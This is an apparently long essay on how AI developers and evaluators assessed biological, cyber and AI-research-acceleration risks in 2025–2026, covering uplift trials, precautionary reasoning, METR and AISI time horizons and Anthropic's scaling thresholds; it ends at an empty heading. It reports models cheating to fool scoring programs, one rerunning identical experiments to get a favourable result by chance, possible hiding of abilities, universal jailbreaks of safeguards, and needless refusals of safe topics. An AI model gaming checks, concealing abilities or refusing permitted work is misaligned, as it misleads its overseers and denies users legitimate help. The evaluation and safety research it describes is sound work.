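In February 2026 Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The company could add safeguards to its own models based on this evidence, but found it too weak to persuade other companies and governments to act.

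Hoping for better evidence, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024 in which some people did basic biology procedures with Claude's help and others with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude made no visible difference. The pilot had only eight participants, so it provided very little evidence either way. Everyone did well, even the internet group, which suggests that hands-on know-how may be less of a barrier than many experts had assumed.

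Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone.

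The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with model access (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five people with only the internet (6.6%).

Nine successes are far too few to measure a difference, so these numbers offer little reassurance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from model access.

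After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that combined results from all the tasks to get more out of the data. They estimated that access to an AI model makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have somewhat reduced their success or more than doubled it. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If 6.6% of novices succeed at the core tasks without AI, the interval for those tasks implies that between about 4.5% and 15.5% would succeed with it.

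Even 2.62 is below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable, which supports the view that the risk from mid-2025 models is small. But Anthropic's limit covered the whole path to a weapon, whereas the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work. The participants were also paid volunteers with eight weeks, and a determined group might spend much longer.

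People who think the risk is large can point out that participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and that those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much bigger benefit on computer-based tasks, where model access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Newer models might close the gap between computer and laboratory results, or it might persist because skills like keeping cells free of contamination are hard to learn from text.

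Neither side could settle the matter with a more precise ratio alone, because the danger also depends on how many people would try to make a weapon and how much harm each success would cause. A laboratory trial can't measure either of these. Hong and colleagues also published six months after their last session, and by then Anthropic had more powerful models than any in the trial.

### Astra, August and September 2026

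OpenAI's third case began with hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

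The announcement referred to strong preliminary results and expert assessments but gave no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company still isolated the environments where it tested its more capable models, restricted their access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

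On 1 September OpenAI gave Astra the formal rating. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when someone opened a file in a well-protected browser. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a protected operating system to gain full control.

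OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. At first, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it warned that its safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on classifiers and monitoring for the rest.

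OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about Astra's hacking ability in 25 days, while Anthropic and OpenAI had spent months or longer unsure about biological risks. Hacking is much easier to test. Researchers can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer, see within hours whether the attack works, and repeat the test safely. They can't ethically ask novices to make a real biological weapon, so they use harmless substitutes and wait weeks for results.

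The precaution was justified in this case, since the model turned out to have the suspected ability. By acting on 7 August, OpenAI had the extra controls in place up to 25 days earlier than if it had waited for the formal rating. The gain was modest, but it came while the company was still training and testing the model, when a mistake could already have caused harm.

### Weak and strong precaution

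Both companies called their decisions about biology precautionary. The many versions of the precautionary principle differ mainly in how much they require. The weak form is the Rio principle of 1992, from which the fishing rules developed. Almost everyone can accept its premise that uncertainty is no excuse for delay, but the principle doesn't specify how much evidence of danger is enough or who has to provide it.

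The strong form of the precautionary principle requires protection whenever an activity might cause serious harm, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, is a well-known example.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation and delay also create risks of serious harm. If regulators approve a new medicine quickly, it may injure patients, but if they delay, other patients may die without it. Sunstein thought the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

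His objection applies clearly to Astra, because a rule against every possible serious harm would forbid OpenAI both to release the model and to withhold it. Attackers may use a released model to break into hospitals or power grids, but without it defenders may miss flaws that attackers later find with another company's model.

A common reply is to confine the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein himself accepted a version of this for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case when decision makers lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they give up by being cautious, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The threats must also be realistic, or any far-fetched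 disaster story would justify a ban.

These conditions fit a narrow filter on questions about biological weapons quite well. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of harm, an engineered pandemic could kill millions, and most users lose almost nothing because of the filter. The conditions fit a complete ban on releasing a model less well, because people would lose far more, including possible medical research. This may be the best defence of the companies' decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, which they released with restrictions on particular uses.

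Irreversibility also favours filters over waiting for proof, because a company can remove a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Some harms from caution are also irreversible, such as deaths that faster research would have prevented. The narrower principle therefore avoids Sunstein's objection only when the worst outcome of acting is clearly less bad than the worst outcome of not acting. People will disagree about whether this is true of more drastic restrictions.

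### Unearned confidence and needless restriction

Some critics think the companies' precaution is far too weak. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' policies that predated the decision on Opus 4. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI, published the essay in a series whose authors speak for themselves.

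Collman and colleagues' main complaint is that companies confuse what they have measured with what is true. They argue that when Anthropic wrote that a safety standard "is appropriate" for its models, it should have written that it believed so. They also warn that a model might hide an ability soon after acquiring it, and they object that companies plan only for the dangers they have thought of. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the chance of having missed something, and to stop when that risk exceeds the benefits.

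The three decisions partly answer this criticism, because Anthropic and OpenAI did not treat an unclear result as proof of safety. But a "cannot rule out" rule covers only the dangers a company has decided to test for. Anthropic's policy at the time left out highly persuasive models, for instance, because the company thought the danger wasn't well enough understood.

The companies also had to rule out that users could defeat the safeguards. Before the release of ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions. OpenAI fixed all seven but acknowledged that people might discover others after release. It judged this risk low enough because such attacks are hard to find and it expected to detect and fix them quickly. That judgement may be right, but it also rests on incomplete testing.

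The demand for a total risk estimate is harder to accept, for the same reasons that Koessler and colleagues advise against basing a strict rule on such estimates alone. Collman and colleagues argue that a guess with stated uncertainty is better than an unstated assumption that the risk is low, which is a good reason to publish estimates. They also predict that honest estimates would show continued scaling to be reckless, but they don't provide an estimate.

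The opposite complaint is that companies restrict useful work to prevent harm that nobody has shown to be likely. Biologists and security researchers are affected most, because their legitimate questions resemble those of attackers. The 16 biologists OpenAI asked to attack ChatGPT agent's safeguards also reported 25 cases in which the model seemed needlessly cautious about safe topics. OpenAI accepted that, under its policy, the model was more likely to refuse too much than too little.

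Precautionary safeguards can also be hard to remove. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might drop the ASL-3 protections if it found that Opus 4 didn't need them. But it would need a convincing test to rule out the danger, and each new model made such a test harder to find. In its 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and keeps the ASL-3 protections. If nobody attempts an attack, Anthropic still won't know whether the safeguards prevented one or were never necessary.

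Giving vetted researchers better access and publishing how often safeguards block legitimate work would reduce the disruption to that work, but would not settle the argument over these safeguards. The cost of safeguards also limits how far companies will follow a precautionary rule. Anthropic could adopt ASL-3 on its own at what it called reasonable cost, but in 2026 it warned that safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

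## Task time horizons as an early-warning signal

Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions after training models whose abilities they couldn't measure precisely. A developer could start preparing earlier if some measure of ability rose steadily enough to project a few months ahead. The best-known candidate is the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out work on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

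A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model can work. When the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR first finds out how long its tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Like new employees, these specialists start out unfamiliar with the project, so someone who already knew it would probably be faster.

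Models then attempt each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ determines how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. Suppose $h$ is 8 hours and $b$ is 0.5. The model then succeeds on 73% of two-hour tasks and 27% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 70 minutes.

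The curve averages over very different tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and estimated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since enlarged its collection of tasks and measured many more models:

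| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
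| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | |

The first three estimates come from METR (2026), a revision published in January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 from 5.3 to 4.9 hours. The corrected values for Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies them from METR's data file.

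The estimate for Astra is harder to compare with the rest. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the old collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the longest horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

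That pace is within the range of earlier estimates, which depend heavily on the starting year. In January METR estimated a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates have mostly been close to four months.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

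The fastest growth estimate may be a poor guide to the future. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so a trend that starts then includes the range where horizons grow more easily.

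Other checks are more reassuring about the trend. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, even where few people finished the task or where it had to estimate the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this remains untested.

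Forecasts based on even a good trend line are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Astra's reported horizon of one work week, three months before the end of the year, is around the top of the forecast's range.

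### From a horizon to a trigger

Because horizons grow by doubling, it is easier to apply the earlier margin formula in doublings than in hours. If $L$ is the danger level, $d$ the lead time, $T$ the doubling time and $e$ the allowance for error in doublings, then

$$\text{trigger} = \frac{L}{2^{\,d/T + e}}$$

Suppose a regulator decides that serious harm becomes plausible at a 50% horizon of 40 hours. (This figure is purely illustrative.) The lead time is six months, and the regulator allows one doubling for error. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by 1.5 doublings during the lead time, so the margin is 2.5 doublings and the trigger is 40/5.7, or about 7 hours. Other doubling times give other triggers:

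| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.1 doublings | 4.8 hours |
| 3.6 months | 1.7 doublings | 6.3 hours |
| 4 months | 1.5 doublings | 7.1 hours |
| 131 days | 1.4 doublings | 7.6 hours |
| 196 days | 0.9 doublings | 10.5 hours |

The highest trigger is more than twice the lowest, but the choice between them would have made little difference to when the regulator acted. On METR's corrected figures, Opus 4.5 passed the lowest trigger in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed the other four two and a half months later. If Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, even the highest trigger would have given about seven months' notice. The difference in timing was small partly by luck, because a single model passed four triggers at once. Still, a regulator using this rule could have acted without settling the dispute over doubling times.

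The lead time matters at least as much. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger rises from 7 to about 12 hours if safeguards and reviews together take three months instead of six, and falls to 2.5 hours if they take a year.

One doubling is about the right allowance for random error near the trigger. GPT-5.2 had an estimated horizon of 5.9 hours, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 1.2 doublings above that. The upper end is about 1.96 standard deviations above the estimate, so the 1.67 standard deviations used earlier come to almost exactly one doubling.

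That allowance doesn't cover the systematic error that ErnestScribbler describes. A factor of 2.3 is another 1.2 doublings, which would lower the trigger from 7 hours to about 3, a level that GPT-5 had passed by August 2025. The extra margin may be unnecessary if the regulator chose the danger level by observing what models with various measured horizons can do, because the same error would then affect both the danger level and the readings, and cancel out.

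### When the tasks run out

Time horizon measurements become much less reliable above the trigger. In the task collection METR used until November, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. It warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks.

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper bound on its horizon, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's David Rein said at the time that the staff "really mean it" when they call the measurement extremely noisy.

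The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of growth at the four-month rate. A regulator could not have learned from METR whether the model had reached the 40-hour danger level. But the whole interval is above the 7-hour trigger, so a regulator using that trigger would have known to act. The tests are more accurate well below the danger level, which is a further reason to act there.

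Cheating can distort time-horizon estimates even more than a lack of tasks. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of growth. Adding tasks won't resolve this, because someone still has to decide what a cheating run shows about a model's ability. A model that fools the scoring program hasn't done the task, though it may have shown a skill that matters for hacking. Here too, all three figures are above 7 hours.

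The readings can also arrive late. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to repair broken tasks and check suspicious runs by hand. It doesn't measure every model, and its main tracker had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 months after their release. Metavert found on 6 October that the tracker's last logged update was from 8 May. If horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.4-fold over those five months. Anyone who bases a rule on METR's figures should either add such delays to the lead time or pay METR to measure faster.

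### Which success rate to use

A new model can show a large jump on the 50% horizon and almost none on the 80% horizon. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the longest 50% horizon rose from 5.9 to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. Opus 4.6 was apparently much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones, although the uncertainty intervals are wide enough that some of this difference could be chance. Under a deployment rule based on the 80% horizon, Opus 4.6 would hardly have counted as an advance.

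Employers who want to hand work to a model without checking it probably care more about the 80% figure. For misuse, a lower success rate may be more relevant, because an attacker who can try a hundred times may need to succeed only once. In the earlier example, the model with an 8-hour horizon would succeed one time in ten on tasks of about 170 hours, if the curve holds for tasks that long. METR doesn't have the tasks to check this.

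### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are more self-contained and have clearer goals than ordinary work, because a program has to be able to score them. METR's *Notes* include a study of code that AI agents wrote for a standard benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR timed very few people, mostly from its own circles.

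OpenAI's internal data support the first complaint. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting a METR-style curve to these two figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, a small fraction of the work week reported for Astra. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares 80% horizons and finds that METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

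Results on METR's own new tasks support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

If benchmark horizons were always twenty times as long as real ones, a regulator could correct for this by setting the danger level twenty times higher. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, which would make a fixed trigger increasingly cautious. The evidence for this depends on which success rate is used. In March, OpenAI's agents had completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones. The same rough curve puts the 50% horizon that month at under an hour, so it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's series. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds much slower growth from June to October. Both results rest on a few months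 of data from a company that estimates its own success rates.

A time horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of what a model can do in biology. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with weaker data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Also, the main worry about biological weapons is that a model might help a person, whereas a horizon measures what the model can do alone. Leading models from mid-2025 could do software tasks that take people hours, yet they gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

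### Cyber horizons

The method works much better for hacking, because a program can check whether an attack worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete without human help. These tasks resemble parts of a real attack, so experts can more easily describe a danger level in terms of task length.

AISI has repeatedly revised its estimate of how fast cyber time horizons are growing. In November 2025 it estimated that they doubled every eight months, a figure the UK government published in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that it is unclear whether a new, faster trend has begun.

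The first revision alone would have changed a rule with a six-month lead time. Horizons grow by a factor of 1.7 in six months at the old rate and 2.4 at the newer one, so a regulator would have had to lower the trigger by about 30% after only three months. A regulator who expects more revisions in the same direction should start with a faster rate than the latest estimate.

AISI's February figure is for 80% reliability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Well-funded attackers can exceed that limit, so the results may understate what they could do.

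Time horizons on offensive cybersecurity tasks have also grown faster in recent years, according to separate estimates from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm tested ten security professionals and estimated that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The firm put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about three hours, a quarter of METR's figure for the same model. Even within computing, then, a regulator can't set a danger threshold using one set of tasks and compare it with a horizon measured on another.

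### Who acts on task length

Few policies require action when a model reaches a particular task length. Anthropic's 2024 policy came close. Its checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours, and the company aimed to meet its ASL-3 security standard, or be close to meeting it, by the time a model reached that point. Anthropic checked for this ability with tests it chose itself rather than with METR's time horizon. The checkpoint was a sensible use of a rough signal because it prompted the company to prepare protections but didn't by itself determine whether a model was safe to release.

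Google DeepMind uses a similar margin with different signals. Its Frontier Safety Framework describes critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards. The company runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold set below each level. This gap is the margin formula's allowance for growth between reviews, and it is meant to flag a model that might reach the level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a later version might do so within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

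Elsewhere, governments and companies mostly cite horizons as evidence of rapid progress. The British government quoted AISI's eight-month figure but tied no requirement to it. The European, Californian and New York laws have compute thresholds, but none based on time horizons. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research, and its own report includes success rates by task length. Such a law would give regulators more frequent measurements from real work, but would not by itself require anyone to act on them.

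## Anthropic's test for a doubling in the pace of AI progress

OpenAI wants developers to track how far AI is speeding up AI research, and Anthropic has a rule for this. Its policy includes a threshold for the pace of progress, because faster AI research could bring every other danger closer at once and leave less time to build safeguards. This is a trend rule, so people only have to compare the current pace with an earlier one and judge what caused the change. In April 2026 Anthropic measured a possible doubling but decided that AI wasn't the cause. In November 2026 it disclosed that it had met the threshold.

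### How Anthropic defines the threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to the automation of research.

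A doubling counts only if progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If Anthropic would have expected 10 points a year on some index, and the fastest sustained pace was 14, the test requires 28 points a year. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

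Anthropic defines doubling the pace of AI progress as making two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows 9-fold. A company moving at double the pace would therefore increase its effective scale 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year, not 18-fold. If a normal year multiplies effective scale by $G$, a year at $r$ times the normal pace multiplies it by $G^r$, so 1.5 times the pace in this example would give a 27-fold increase.

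Doubling researchers' productivity would usually fall well short of doubling the pace of AI progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments, and good ideas become harder to find.

Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. The original text referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either progress or productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress. In July it addressed the case where other sources of progress weaken, so that the pace would fall by half without AI, and AI makes up the difference. AI would then have doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, but the measured pace would be unchanged. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, because AI might continue only to offset the slowdown.

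That decision makes the test easier to check, since people can measure the actual pace but not the pace in a world without AI. It also means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

### What crossing the threshold requires

Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The policy can require a delay only through separate commitments that depend on what competitors do. At this threshold, the company plans to:

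- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models
- test its models' tendencies systematically, partly by examining their internal workings
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes together
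- report on this work in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one outside expert.

Much of this was under way before November. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met its jailbreak goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. GovAI says the company's commitment at this threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets rather than hard commitments.

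Outside review is the duty with the clearest trigger. It applies when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to cross the threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't assess the risk. At least one organisation with no financial interest in Anthropic must then see a nearly complete version and comment on it publicly.

Anthropic recommends far more for the industry as a whole, including security against the strongest plausible attackers and a strong argument that no insider, not even the chief executive, could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. It says it can't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own.

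### Measuring the pace on one scale

A single benchmark can't show the pace of AI progress over several years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a method that avoids this problem by adapting the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model.

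The method is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. In a common form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Anthropic used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. No model has to take every test, since a few benchmarks in common are enough to connect two models.

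Even this method needs some tests that are hard for the newest model. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and an $a$ of 0.2, models with capabilities of 150, 160 and 170 would score 73%, 95% and 99%. Going from 150 to 160 adds 22 points to the score, but going from 160 to 170 adds only 4, so at the top of the range a small error in the score causes a large error in the capability estimate. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its estimated capability had a wide margin of error.

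To measure acceleration, Anthropic plotted the models that had advanced its own frontier against their dates. It chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and calculated

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points per month after the breakpoint}}{\text{points per month before the breakpoint}}$$

A ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled. The choice of breakpoint can change the ratio a lot because there are so few models. Suppose four models score 100, 112, 116 and 130 in months 0, 12, 18 and 24. Straight lines between the end points of each period give a ratio of 1.5 if the break is at month 12 and 2.6 if it is at month 18. If the last model had scored 127, the ratio for a break at month 18 would be 2.1.

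Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models to see how much the result changed. It then repeated the calculation as of earlier release dates to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

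The test also detects a doubling late. If an index normally rises by 1 point a month and the pace doubles, the gap from the old trend grows by 1 point a month. With a measurement error of 3 points and the earlier allowance of 1.67 standard deviations, the gap must reach about 5 points to stand out, which takes five months. The research behind the faster progress happened even earlier.

### Why Anthropic discounted the result in April

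Even the lowest ratio was close to 2, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was that people had made the advances behind the jump. The staff involved confirmed in interviews with the company that they had received little help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admitted that this was the claim it could least support in public, because the details would help competitors, but it gave outside reviewers more information. Later evidence makes the claim fairly plausible, since METR also came to think that factors other than AI had probably played the larger role in late 2025. For example, an unusually large model can produce a jump that its successors don't repeat.

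Anthropic also argued that the slope measures only past progress. The rise up to Mythos Preview reflected the research that produced it, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. Anyone can check this reasoning, and it is correct. But it also means the index could not show what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors, which matters because the current policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed.

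For the model's own contribution, Anthropic relied on a survey. Technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI at all, and the geometric mean was about 4×. The company calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than 2×, because research also needs compute, and that reaching 2× would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, that implies

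$$40^{\beta} = 2, \quad \text{so} \quad \beta \approx 0.19 \quad \text{and} \quad 4^{\beta} \approx 1.3$$

A fourfold gain in productivity would then speed up progress by about 30%. If the exponent were 0.5 instead, the same gain would double the pace. Outsiders can't check the survey or the exponent, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Staff had also claimed in the first weeks that the model had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, or different. Sometimes the model had carried out an idea that a person had specified. This is useful evidence against exaggerated claims, but Anthropic checked only the contributions that people reported, so it would have missed any that nobody noticed. Outsiders cannot verify these findings either.

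The company gave most weight to a broader judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees, watched their work, and concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one session, a user caught four factual errors in a tutorial the model was writing. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance. Of 18 staff surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Formal tests no longer helped, because the model exceeded the top human thresholds on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks.

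These failures are good evidence that the model couldn't replace researchers, but weaker evidence about the pace of progress, which might double while people still do the hardest parts. Anthropic considered this unlikely because it expected dramatic acceleration to require either very broad abilities or extreme specialised ones. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar argument in the company's February Risk Report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk, and that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence.

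### From April to November

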